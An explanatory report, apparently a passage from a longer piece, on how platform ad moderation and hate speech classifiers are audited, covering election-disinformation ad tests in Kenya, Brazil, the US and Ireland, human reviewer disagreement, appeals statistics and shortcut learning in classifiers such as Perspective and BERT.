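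Meta replied that it had teams of Swahili speakers and detection technology in place. On 20 July it published an account of its election preparations. It had acted on more than 37,000 pieces of content in Kenya for hate speech in the six months to the end of April. Global Witness then resubmitted two of the ads, one in each language, and Facebook approved both, as reported in WHYY's *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech*.

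Nienke Palstra, a campaigner at Global Witness, told reporters that the 37,000 was "probably the tip of the iceberg". She may have been right, but 20 ads cannot show it. Meta catches some hate speech in Kenya, whether through software or users' reports, so its overall miss rate there must be below 100 per cent. Without knowing that rate, nobody can work out from the 37,000 how much hate speech Meta missed.

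### Brazil: rejected for missing identification

Amnesty International faced a similar complication in its Brazilian test of August 2026, but had prepared for it. It submitted 15 ads in Brazilian Portuguese to Facebook, aimed at people aged 16 and over, who can vote in Brazil. Fourteen contained election disinformation modelled on narratives that Amnesty had found on Facebook and X between January and May. Seven of these made misleading claims about candidates and electoral institutions, and the other seven gave false information that could interfere with voting, such as a wrong date or a wrong list of candidates. The fifteenth ad was neutral.

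Amnesty used a dedicated research account that had not completed the identity check Meta requires of anyone who advertises about elections or politics. The researchers submitted the ads from London without disguising their location, and they did not declare the ads as political.

Facebook approved eight of the 14 disinformation ads. It refused the other six and the neutral ad, saying that all seven appeared to concern a social issue, an election or politics, so the account had to verify its identity first. Facebook did not mention false information in any of the notices.

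Facebook refused the harmless neutral ad on the same ground as six of the 14 others, so an ad did not have to be false to trigger the refusal. The six refusals therefore do not establish a catch rate of 43 per cent. As Amnesty International acknowledges, the notices do not show what Facebook would have done with the six ads if the account had been verified. It might have caught all of them or none, so its miss rate for false information in this set could be anywhere from 57 per cent (the eight confirmed misses) to 100 per cent.

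The eight approvals are stronger evidence than they would be in a test from a verified account. All eight ads concerned an election and came from an unverified advertiser abroad, so Facebook should have stopped them even if they had been true. It missed both the false content and the political subject.

Amnesty International also reports that Facebook seemed better at recognising some types of ad than others. It rejected five of seven ads that portrayed political opponents as criminals, traitors or illegitimate, but approved three of four that called for the military to take power. One ad in the first group claimed that President Lula would steal the election, and one in the second told people not to vote so that the military could take over. Since every rejection was for missing identification, the difference at most shows how well Facebook recognised each type of ad as political, and with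 so few ads in each group, it could easily be chance.

### The same ads, two days apart

Even when the reason for a decision is clear, the decision may not be stable. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *TikTok and Facebook fail to detect election disinformation in the U.S* describes a test from the 2022 American midterms in which researchers submitted the same 20 ads to Facebook twice. In the first run, Facebook approved three of the ten English ads and two of the ten Spanish ones. Two days later, it approved two in English and five in Spanish.

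Several things had changed between the two runs:

- The researchers used a different dummy account.
- They posted from the United States, having posted from the United Kingdom the first time.
- Two days had passed, in which Facebook could have adjusted its software or assigned other staff.
- Facebook had already reviewed the same ads once.

Because all of these changed together, nobody can tell which of them mattered. Greater leniency toward advertisers inside the country would explain why Facebook approved more Spanish ads the second time, but not why it approved fewer English ones.

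Perhaps none of them mattered. Cybersecurity for Democracy reports that Facebook approved two Spanish ads in both runs, one telling people to vote twice and another claiming that only vaccinated people could vote in person. Those were the only two it approved in the first run, so the rise from 20 to 50 per cent comes from three ads that it first rejected and then approved. If a changed decision is equally likely to go either way, three changes will all go in the same direction one time in four, which is often enough that the rise needs no special explanation.

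When a platform rejects an ad on Monday and approves the identical ad on Wednesday, at least one decision is wrong. The reversal also means that a single submission is a poor guide to how the platform will treat the same ad next time.

An approval rate can stay the same while decisions on individual ads change. In Brazil in 2022, Global Witness submitted a set of ten election ads to Facebook in September and again before the October run-off. Facebook approved five of the ten each time, but they were not the same five.

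Rejections are harder to interpret when ads are retested after the first results are published. In August, Facebook approved all ten ads in Global Witness's first Brazilian set. The group resubmitted them from a new account in September, after it had published its findings and Meta had responded, and Facebook approved four. Meta may have improved its detection of election disinformation, or it may have learned to block those particular claims. Global Witness also submitted ten ads in September that were new to Facebook, which approved five. That result is better evidence of how Facebook handled unfamiliar disinformation, but the size of the improvement is still hard to estimate because the new ads may have been easier or harder to catch than the old ones.

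### Comparing languages

The two American runs also gave opposite results on language. In the first, Facebook was slightly worse at catching disinformation in English, and in the second, it was much worse in Spanish. Cybersecurity for Democracy adds that in both runs Facebook approved English ads suggesting a changed election date but rejected the Spanish versions. Neither run alone is enough to show which language Facebook handles better.

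Tests in which everything passes are even less useful for this purpose. After the edits in Kenya, Facebook had approved all ten ads in each language, and Global Witness concluded that Facebook had been "totally unable" to detect the English content. That is a fair description of the ten English ads, but it doesn't show that Facebook is equally bad in both languages. The interval for 10 approvals out of 10 starts at 69 per cent, so the true approval rates could differ. If Facebook missed 90 per cent of such ads in English and 99 per cent in Swahili, it would still approve all 20 in about three tests out of ten.

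Similarly, if every pupil in two classes fails an exam, the teacher learns that the exam was too hard for both classes but not which class knows more. To compare two languages, a tester needs ads that the platform sometimes catches in at least one of them. The three rejected English ads in Kenya hint at a difference, since Facebook's rule on grammar and profanity stopped no Swahili ads. But not all the ads contained profanity or mistakes, and a difference of three to none could easily be due to chance.

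### Why a test needs harmless ads

Most ad tests have contained only violating ads. A platform that rejected every ad would get a perfect score on such a test, although it would be useless to advertisers. YouTube rejected all 20 election ads in the American midterm test, but it might also have rejected a truthful reminder to vote from the same unverified British account. The researchers did not submit one, so they could not tell.

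Harmless ads, known as controls, solve this problem if they resemble the violating ads in everything except the violation. A control for an ad with a false voting date would give the correct date in the same language and format, from the same account. If the platform approves the true version and rejects the false one, it has probably responded to the falsehood. If it rejects both, it has probably responded to the subject or the account.

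Amnesty's single neutral ad was enough to expose the identity check because Facebook stated its reason. Estimating a false-alarm rate takes more than one ad. Matias and colleagues could estimate one because the companies' rules on election advertising allowed all of their ads. Google wrongly prohibited none of them. Facebook wrongly prohibited 4.2 per cent overall, including 4.9 per cent of those for civic events unconnected with an election and 17.5 per cent of those promoting government websites.

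## Would human reviewers have caught it?

In May 2024 TikTok approved 16 ads with false information about the coming European elections. Global Witness had written the ads for Irish audiences. They included a notice that the voting age had been raised to 21 and warnings to stay at home because of violence at the polls. TikTok later said that its software had detected the violation but a moderator had approved the ads through "human error", according to *TikTok fails 'disinformation test' before EU vote, study shows*, an AFP report carried by eNCA.

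Auditors usually assume that anyone who looked at such ads would reject them, but they rarely test this. The Irish test is a strong counterexample because the moderator's task was easy. TikTok bans political ads, so the moderator only had to see that the ads were about an election and did not need to know the Irish voting age.

TikTok gave the same explanation after the second South African test in 2023. Both times outsiders had only the company's word for it. One person's mistake is also less embarrassing for TikTok than software that cannot recognise a false voting notice. The 16 approvals may also come from a single mistake if one moderator handled them all. Global Witness paid £10 to run an ad that contained no disinformation and broke only the ban on political advertising. No later check stopped the ad before the money ran out, by which time it had appeared 12,000 times.

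If TikTok's account is right, the order of the checks matters, because a moderator who sees only the ads that software has flagged cannot catch one that the software missed. This kind of review can reduce false alarms, but it cannot reduce misses and may add to them. Suppose the software flags 80 of 100 violating ads and moderators wrongly clear one in ten of those. The platform then rejects 72 ads and misses 28, up from 20 with the software alone.

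Records from Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community with the help of simple bots, suggest that when people overrule a bot, they mostly restore content it removed. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 communities. In 93 per cent of disputed cases where a bot acted first and a person acted last, the bot had removed something and a person then restored it. Many of these reversals corrected false alarms, such as when a bot removed a harmless comment because the word "europoor" matched a filter for racism.

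### Four kinds of reviewer

An ordinary native speaker, a trained moderator, a policy expert and an appeals body may judge the same ad differently.

A native speaker understands the words but may never have read the policy, and may flag too much. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, cites research by Waseem in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even when both had training.

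A trained moderator knows the policy but has little time. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) simulated the review of tweets, assuming that each moderator would review 100 an hour, or one every 36 seconds. They considered their assumptions more generous than platforms' usual practice.

Policy experts write the rules or settle the hard cases that moderators escalate. A case can be hard because the same word may be a slur when one person uses it and self-empowering when another does, as Meta points out. An appeals body reviews only disputed cases and may take weeks on each.

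Meta conceded that Facebook should not have approved the Ethiopian ads, but its staff knew about the complaint and could take as long as they needed. The concession doesn't show that a moderator with half a minute would have rejected the ads.

### Content that people flagged and platforms left up

Two studies come close to testing the auditors' assumption. In both, people labelled ordinary posts under a platform's own policy, and the researchers checked how the platform had handled those posts.

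Tonneau and colleagues employed 36 trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Three people judged each tweet under Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. Five months later, 80 per cent of the tweets labelled as hateful were still online. The hateful tweets had disappeared only slightly more often than the others, and users may have deleted some of them.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. Bluesky uses software and human moderators to attach labels such as "porn", "rude" or "threat". In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged that 2.7 per cent deserved a label, and Bluesky had labelled only 12 per cent of those. They also chose 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and judged 35 per cent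 to be violations.

So people flagged a good deal of what both platforms had left alone. But they agreed with Bluesky about nearly two-thirds of the lookalike posts, so resemblance to forbidden content is a poor predictor of what people will flag. The Bluesky annotators were the researchers, who had no moderation queue to clear. Some of the posts, unlike the approved ads, may never have been reviewed.

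### What an appeals body found

The Digital Services Act lets people in the European Union challenge a platform's decision before an independent dispute settlement body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, checks whether the decision was consistent with the platform's own policies. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that from April 2025 to March 2026 it reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up content that someone had reported as hate speech, and overturned 1,006 of them, or 70 per cent. The rate was 83 per cent for TikTok, 74 for Instagram, 61 for Facebook and 58 for YouTube.

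These figures leave out default decisions, in which the centre rules in the user's favour because the platform has not supplied the content. Defaults made up 72 per cent of all the centre's decisions, so counting them would have inflated the result.

Even so, 70 per cent is not a miss rate, because the centre reviews only decisions that somebody disputes. Suppose platforms leave up 100,000 reported posts, and 2,000 of those decisions are wrong. If users dispute 1,006 of the wrong decisions and 427 of the right ones, the centre will overturn 70 per cent of the decisions it reviews, although only 2 per cent of the platforms' decisions were wrong.

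Campaigners also influenced which cases the centre saw. Three organisations that work against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes it reviewed. The centre sided with the Slovak group digiQ in 84 per cent of its cases and with the Polish "NEVER AGAIN" Association in 64 per cent. The gap may reflect how each group chose its cases as much as how well platforms moderate Slovak and Polish.

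In three out of ten hate speech disputes, Appeals Centre Europe found that the content did not break the policy, although someone had reported it and then appealed. The centre also overturned 35 of the 77 hate speech removals it reviewed, so it found wrongful removals as well as missed violations. Platforms often do not accept the centre's view, and it knows of only a handful of the three groups' cases in which a platform carried out its decision.

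### People and models applying the same policy

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six AI models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers keep their ads away from unsuitable videos. The policy covered three subjects: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. The researchers turned the policy into yes-or-no questions for the models, such as whether a video features alcohol, and any "yes" flagged the video. People and models judged at most the first 60 seconds of each video.

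The table gives results for the human reviewers and four of the models. Precision is the share of flagged videos that belonged in the category. F1 combines precision and the miss rate into one score, with 1 as the best possible.

| Reviewer | Precision | Miss rate | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 98% | 3% | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 2% | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 5% | 0.91 | $28 |
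| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 15% | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 17% | 0.87 | $419 |

The human reviewers were more accurate overall, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Gemini 2.0 Flash missed no more violations than they did, at about a seventeenth of the cost. GPT-4o did much worse on one subject, missing 36 per cent of the videos about death, injury and conflict. These models are now old, so the gap in accuracy may have closed.

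The human score probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy. It came from a senior colleague checking a sample of their answers, so it partly measures agreement within one team. The checks did find mistakes, such as when one reviewer passed a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, that all six models had flagged, and the senior colleague sided with the models. But all six models wrongly classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content.

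*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people agreed with each other and with models. Two researchers and seven models applied Bluesky's one-sentence definition of "rude" to about 1,300 posts, 520 of which Bluesky's moderators had labelled rude. The human judges agreed with one another on 83 to 92 per cent of the posts, depending on the pair. The models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84 to 91 per cent. For this rule, replacing a person with a model would change about as many decisions as replacing one person with another.

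Pinterest estimates how often users see violations by having a language model label samples of content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) reports that the model's decisions are comparable in quality to human ones, at less than a tenth of the cost. Pinterest checks the model against labels from policy experts and against the majority vote of three human reviewers, which is a higher standard than the single moderator who, by TikTok's account, cleared the Irish ads.

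Human teams can also miss many violations in ordinary work. Meta tested new systems on adult sexual solicitation, and they caught twice as many violations as its staff. If both reviewed the same material, the staff missed more than half of the violations.

### Why reviewers disagree

Some disagreement between reviewers is error, though careful reviewers disagree too. Reviewers get careless, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, notes that paid annotators may choose whatever labels earn them the most money.

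Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The percentage of items they agree on can mislead because violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of the same 1,000 ads, but only three ads appear on both lists. They agree on 98.6 per cent of the ads, nearly all of them harmless, yet kappa is only about 0.29.

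The native speakers who labelled tweets for Tonneau and colleagues reached only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.50, despite training and shared instructions. Across the eight languages, kappa ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. The Bluesky annotators agreed more, with a kappa of 0.81, but agreement was much lower on hard cases. When two models labelled a post differently, two of the researchers judged which label was better, and their kappa was 0.27. For example, one model labelled an obscene insult to Christ "intolerant" and the other labelled it "rude". One researcher accepted both labels, while the other accepted only "intolerant".

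Reviewers' beliefs also affect their labels. *Beyond Consensus* reports that annotators' political and racial attitudes correlate with what they consider toxic, including how they judge African American English. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that annotators' ethnicity and gender were consistently linked to sharply divided labels for hate speech and toxicity.

Choosing reviewers from the targeted group changes the labels, but not always in the same direction. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Members of a group may also disagree with each other, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* argues in the case of slurs. A platform that hires different reviewers may therefore enforce a somewhat different rule, even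 if its written policy stays the same.

### Which violations people agree on

People agree most when the violation is visible in the content itself. In the Twitter study, kappa averaged 0.71 for adult content across the eight languages, and 0.67 for whether a hateful tweet was violent. Tonneau and colleagues also found the highest agreement on the most extreme hate speech. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 20 Instagram comments from a batch of racist abuse after a football match in March 2026, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. It found that all 20 broke Meta's rules.

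Agreement is lower when the decision depends on something outside the text, such as the speaker's intent, the relationship between two people or a contested fact. Reddit moderators disagreed on about one case in seven. Trolling made up about 10 per cent of disputed cases but 5 per cent of undisputed ones, and hate speech and harassment were also more common among the disputed cases. Moderators seldom argued about spam or formatting. The communities were mostly political or controversial, which may have raised the number of disputes. However, a case that only one moderator examined could not count as disputed, which may have lowered it.

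Appeals Centre Europe's results for content left up follow a similar pattern. The centre sided with the person who complained in 75 per cent of cases about violence and crime, but in only 37 per cent of harassment cases and 31 per cent of misinformation cases.

It is less clear whether human reviewers would have caught scams. Annotators in the Twitter study agreed only weakly on them (kappa of 0.25), while Appeals Centre Europe found violations in 36 of the 45 suspected scams it reviewed. The annotators judged only the text of each tweet, and a fraudulent offer can read exactly like a genuine one.

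Most of the ads in the Ethiopian, Kenyan and Myanmar tests called openly for violence against an ethnic group. A reviewer who knew the language and the policy would very probably have flagged them, given time to read them properly. Reviewers would be more likely to disagree about the conspiracy theories in the Indian test or the misleading claims about candidates in the Brazilian one. Whether a reviewer would catch a false voting date depends largely on whether they know the real one.

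## How does a trained classifier end up applying a different rule from the written one?

A conventionally trained policy classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, not from the written policy. It applies whatever pattern best reproduces their labels. In tests of hate speech classifiers, that pattern has often depended heavily on slurs and the names of groups, regardless of how they were used.

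### From policy text to score

A written policy might forbid dehumanising people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or disability. A company first turns the policy into guidelines for labellers, which replace the open-ended idea of dehumanisation with definitions and examples, such as comparisons to vermin or disease. The guidelines make labelling faster and more consistent, but labellers will be less sure about a statement that resembles none of the examples, such as "They would be happier somewhere with a keeper and a good fence."

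Labellers then go through thousands of posts, often choosing only between "hateful" and "not hateful", so the label does not record their reasons. Someone who marks "[group] are vermin" as hateful is objecting to the comparison, but the label would be the same if they had objected to the group's name. Labellers also misread people who write differently from them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites an experiment in which labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew it was probably in African American English.

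The choice of training examples can also teach a classifier the wrong rule. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one well-known collection of tweets, one person wrote 70 per cent of those labelled sexist and another wrote 90 per cent of those labelled racist. A model could do well on that collection by learning to recognise those two people's writing styles.

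Training adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible, and the model can rely on any feature that helps predict them. Hartmann and colleagues looked at sentences in HateXplain, a research dataset, that contained ordinary words for marginalised groups, such as "Muslim" or "women", and found that labellers had marked 85 per cent of them as hate speech. A rule that flagged all of these sentences would be right 85 per cent of the time, even if it checked only for those words.

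Finally, the model reduces each post to a score, which does not identify the part of the policy that the post broke. The score is also easy to misread as a measure of severity. Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores text for toxicity. According to its documentation, a comment with a score of 0.9 is not necessarily more toxic than one with 0.7. The higher score means only that the model gives toxicity a higher probability.

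For the policy on dehumanisation, the classifier probably learns to respond to group names and insults. It flags "[group] are vermin" but misses the polite remark about the keeper and the fence, which contains neither. It also flags "Stop calling [group] vermin", because it contains both.

### Testing for the learned rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of tests that exposes this pattern in real classifiers. They interviewed 21 staff members at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, and reviewed earlier research. From this, they listed 59 things a hate speech classifier should be able to do, and kept 29 that they could test with clear right answers.

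Eighteen of the tests consist of hateful statements, each covering one type, such as threats or slurs. The other 11 consist of harmless statements that closely resemble hateful ones. Test items that look alike but differ in what they do are called *contrast cases*. The researchers made most of the statements by filling in templates such as "I hate [group]" with seven groups. Five trained annotators checked each statement. The researchers dropped any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728 statements.

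The researchers tested Perspective, the commercial product SiftNinja, and two copies of the language model BERT that they had trained on different collections of labelled tweets. The table gives the share of wrong decisions in six of the tests. A wrong decision is a miss if the statement is hateful and a false alarm if it is harmless.

| Type of statement | Example | Correct label | Perspective | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset |
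|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open dehumanisation | "[group] are scum." | Hateful | 1% | 9% | 19% |
| Implicit insult | "[group] belong in a zoo." | Hateful | 15% | 29% | 39% |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two [group]." | Harmless | 16% | 79% | 41% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | Harmless | 84% | 73% | 67% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | Harmless | 96% | 87% | 88% |
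| Harmless swearing | "I wish someone could get me the f*ck out of here." | Harmless | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Perspective caught nearly all the open dehumanisation, but it also flagged most of the statements objecting to it. A platform that looked only at the first row would conclude that the classifier enforced the policy almost perfectly. Even the second row may overstate performance, since the example of an implicit insult still names the group. SiftNinja's low false-alarm rate doesn't show that it works well, because it missed 91 per cent of all the hateful statements.

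These differences don't show up in average accuracy. On tweets held back from their training collections, the two BERT models had nearly equal F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.70, averaged over hateful and harmless tweets. Yet one flagged neutral mentions of a group about twice as often as the other. It also labelled only 35 per cent of the template statements about women correctly, compared with 69 to 74 per cent for the other six groups, although the statements differed only in the group's name.

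Ordinary test data rarely reveals a shortcut because it comes from the same source as the training data. If most sentences that name a group are hateful in both, flagging the group's name works equally well in both. Contrast cases can reveal the shortcut because a group's name no longer predicts whether a sentence is hateful. HateCheck's average can also be misleading because 69 per cent of its statements are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would be right more often than either BERT model (63 and 60 per cent).

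*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with 36,582 statements in total. Native speakers experienced in hate speech research adapted the English statements instead of translating them literally. The researchers then trained a multilingual model on hate speech labels in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese only, and tested it in all ten languages. In French, it caught 92 per cent of the open dehumanisation but wrongly flagged 77 per cent of the statements that quoted hate to condemn it. Its training included no French labels, so the rule it applied in French, with the same fault, must have come from the other languages.

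A failure on these tests is more informative than a pass because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, a good result only rules out one weakness. The English statements average nine words and come without a speaker, a conversation or a picture. The results for Perspective date from December 2020, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence about current software.

### An audit of five commercial services

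In 2024 Hartmann and colleagues ran a much larger audit of five moderation services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's Moderation API and Perspective. A website sends a text to the service, receives scores for categories such as insult or threat, and decides what to do with them. Meta builds its own classifiers, so the audit is not direct evidence about Facebook.

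The researchers sent more than five million queries between March and August, using four labeled English datasets. ToxiGen and SBIC focus on *implicit hate*, which means hateful statements that contain no slur, profanity or open insult. Much of ToxiGen is machine-generated, while SBIC consists of real posts. Civil Comments, which has longer texts, and HateXplain, which has shorter ones, contain more explicit hate. Each service has its own categories, so the researchers chose those that best matched each dataset and used the highest score.

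Each cell in the table gives the miss rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Service | ToxiGen (implicit) | SBIC (implicit) | Civil Comments (explicit) | HateXplain (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% / 7% | 25% / 13% | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% |
| Google | 36% / 39% | 22% / 50% | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% |
| Microsoft | 64% / 16% | 42% / 32% | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% |
| OpenAI | about 54% / 6% | 53% / 9% | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% |
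| Perspective | 75% / 1% | 55% / 22% | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% |

(The paper gives OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33.2 per cent. That is incompatible with the accuracy and false-alarm rate in the same row, which imply about 54 per cent, so the table uses the higher figure.)

All five services missed more of the implicit hate than of the explicit hate in Civil Comments. On HateXplain, the main problem was false alarms. Google missed very little explicit hate, but it did so by flagging more than half of the harmless posts too.

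Some of these errors come from the threshold rather than the learned rule. A measure called AUC can help separate the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50 per cent is no better than chance. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, but its AUC was 83 per cent, so a lower threshold would have caught much more with a moderate increase in false alarms. Google's and Microsoft's classifiers had AUCs of 65 and 67 per cent on the same dataset, and no threshold could have made them accurate.

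Hartmann and colleagues report mostly AUC, and few error rates, for individual target groups. The services did best on posts about women and generally worse on posts about LGBTQIA+, disabled and Jewish people. On ToxiGen, Microsoft's AUC was 49 per cent for LGBTQIA+ people and Google's was 41 per cent for disabled people, while OpenAI's stayed between 82 and 93 per cent for all eight groups. Google's false-alarm rate on ToxiGen reached 99 per cent for some groups. It flagged 385 of 400 posts about Jewish people, though only half of the 400 were hateful. Most of the services, though, often missed hate against disabled people.

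The researchers ran two further experiments to find the reasons. In the first, they changed only the name of the group in a sentence. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 for toxicity and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. Replacing "straight" with "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24, whereas words for Latino people tended to lower them. Neither of the first two sentences breaks a rule against hate speech, so changing the group's name should not change the score. These differences are strong evidence that the classifiers use the name as a shortcut, because measuring them does not depend on anyone's labels.

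The second experiment hid words from the services to estimate how much each word had contributed to a wrong decision. Words such as "gay" and "jews" contributed heavily to false alarms, while pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" contributed to misses.

Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Depending on the service, 19 to 28 per cent of the misses were implicit hate, and another 8 to 15 per cent referred to the target group by an unfamiliar expression. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group made up 6 to 27 per cent of the false alarms. But the researchers thought the services were right to pass 7 to 12 per cent of the supposed misses, because those posts were not hateful and the datasets had mislabelled them.

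The audit is also limited as a test of enforcement because it compared the services' outputs with the datasets' labels, not with the services' own rules. A service might follow its own definition of hate speech and still disagree with a dataset. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not publish detailed definitions, so outsiders cannot check whether their models follow them.

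Two of the audited services are being shut down. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, shortly before the audit began, and will retire it in March 2027 in favour of a newer product. Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no help with moving to another tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) notes that Perspective's model changed over time without version numbers, which makes older results hard to reproduce.

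OpenAI introduced a new moderation model in September 2024, and its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports a 42 per cent improvement over the previous one in an internal test of 40 languages. Amazon has closed some parts of Comprehend to new customers, according to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*, but AWS's *DetectToxicContent* still describes the toxicity detector. The audit used Google's version 2, which dates from August 2023, according to Google Cloud's *Natural Language release notes*. The error rates in the table therefore describe the services as they were in 2024.

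### Do misses and false alarms have the same cause?

Sabadin and colleagues argue that moderation systems judge a message by its form (its words and surface features) when they should judge its function (what the message does). A system that associates harm with certain words will flag harmless messages that contain them and pass harmful messages that don't.

If this is right, fixing one of the two errors on its own can make the other worse. A platform that raises its threshold to stop flagging a dialect will also miss more of the abuse aimed at people who speak it.

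They argue partly from African American English, which classifiers have labelled offensive up to twice as often as other English. English has more training data than any other language, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation. They also cite HateCheck, where all four systems wrongly flagged most reclaimed slurs. The 2024 audit independently supports the argument, since group names raised the scores of harmless posts and many of the missed posts lacked a familiar group name.

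Sabadin and colleagues sort the published evidence into seven failure modes:

| Failure mode | Main error |
|---|---|
| Treating features of a dialect as signs of harm | False alarms |
| Mistaking banter or reclaimed slurs within a group for an attack | False alarms |
| Treating the name of a group as a sign of harm | False alarms |
| Reproducing the prejudices of the labellers | Both |
| Performing badly in languages with little training data | Misses |
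| Failing on mixed languages or an unusual script | Misses |
| Overlooking harmful behaviour that involves no suspicious words | Misses |

The message "don't tell your mum about our chats" may be a sign of grooming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but not if an older sibling sends it about a surprise present. The words alone can't distinguish the two cases, so judging what a message is meant to do would sometimes require information about the sender and the rest of the conversation.

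The paper discloses that all three authors work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that develops systems of the kind they recommend. It also acknowledges that its evidence on false alarms comes mostly from English dialects and its evidence on misses mostly from low-resource languages, so the claim that the same communities suffer from both is largely an inference. In its experiment, which covered eleven languages, existing systems were nearly always worse than native speakers at telling implicit hate from harmless content that resembles it. The experiment did not test whether a system designed to judge a message's function would do better, and the data needed to test this for grooming, coercion and scams does not exist. Such a system would still have to understand each language and would need to read more private conversation, and people would still have to decide which behaviour is harmful.

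Perspective and both BERT models almost never flagged harmless swearing, even though they caught most hateful uses of profanity. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this to the models having seen plenty of harmless swearing in training. If so, classifiers can learn to distinguish between uses of the same word, but only when the training data contains enough examples of each.

Reliance on form is also a poor explanation for some of the most striking ad test results. In HateCheck, Perspective flagged every direct threat against a protected group, including immigrants. In South Africa in 2023, Facebook approved nine of ten English ads against foreigners, from a set that included calls for the police to kill migrants. A crude rule based on violent words and group names should have flagged those calls, so the threshold or some other part of the review process is a more likely cause. A learned shortcut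 better explains TikTok's decisions before the 2024 American election, which seemed to depend on whether an ad named a candidate.

### Vague policy, bad labels or bad learning?

A classifier can depart from a policy's intended meaning because the policy is vague, because labellers applied a clear policy badly, or because the model learned the wrong pattern from good labels. Each of these causes can produce the same wrong decision, but each needs a different fix.

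A policy is vague if careful people who have read it still disagree about what it forbids. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because they found no broad agreement on when a joke is hateful, which one interviewee called "a value judgment thing". More training data will not help a classifier apply a vague policy, because the labels will contradict each other.

Annotators can disagree because they misapply a clear policy, which is easy to confuse with the policy being vague. In the multilingual suite, three annotators checked each statement, and they disagreed more than the English annotators had. Language experts reviewed the disputed statements and found that the annotators had usually failed to follow the guidelines. Some German annotators, for example, had marked a plainly hateful slur as harmless. Röttger and colleagues therefore kept the intended labels.

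In the French part of the suite, annotators labelled 55 per cent of the harmless contrast cases as hateful, and the cause is hard to diagnose. Sabadin and colleagues treat these cases as contested, whereas the language experts blamed most of the disagreement across the suite on annotators who ignored the guidelines. Having a second, better-trained group label the same cases could help show which explanation is right. If they mostly chose the intended labels, the first group probably labelled badly. If they split in the same way, the guidelines are probably unclear.

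Arabic is a better example of bad learning because native speakers could make a distinction that the systems could not. Individual annotators separated implicit hate from the harmless contrast cases with a balanced accuracy of 86 per cent (the average of the share of hateful cases they caught and the share of harmless cases they passed). None of the five systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested had an AUC above 59 per cent on the same cases.

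A platform could look for all three problems in one sample of posts. It would ask several policy experts to judge each post separately, using only the written policy, and then compare their judgments with the training labels for similar posts and with the classifier's decisions. The sample should include contrast cases that were not in the classifier's training data.

| Evidence | Vague policy | Clear policy, badly labelled | Good labels, badly learned |
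|---|---|---|---|
| Do the experts agree with one another? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do the training labels match the experts' judgments? | There is no single judgment to match | Often not | Yes |
| What does the classifier get wrong? | Hard to say without an agreed answer | The same things as the labellers | Contrast cases that people label correctly |
| What would help? | Rewriting the policy | Training the labellers and relabelling | Adding contrast cases or changing the model |

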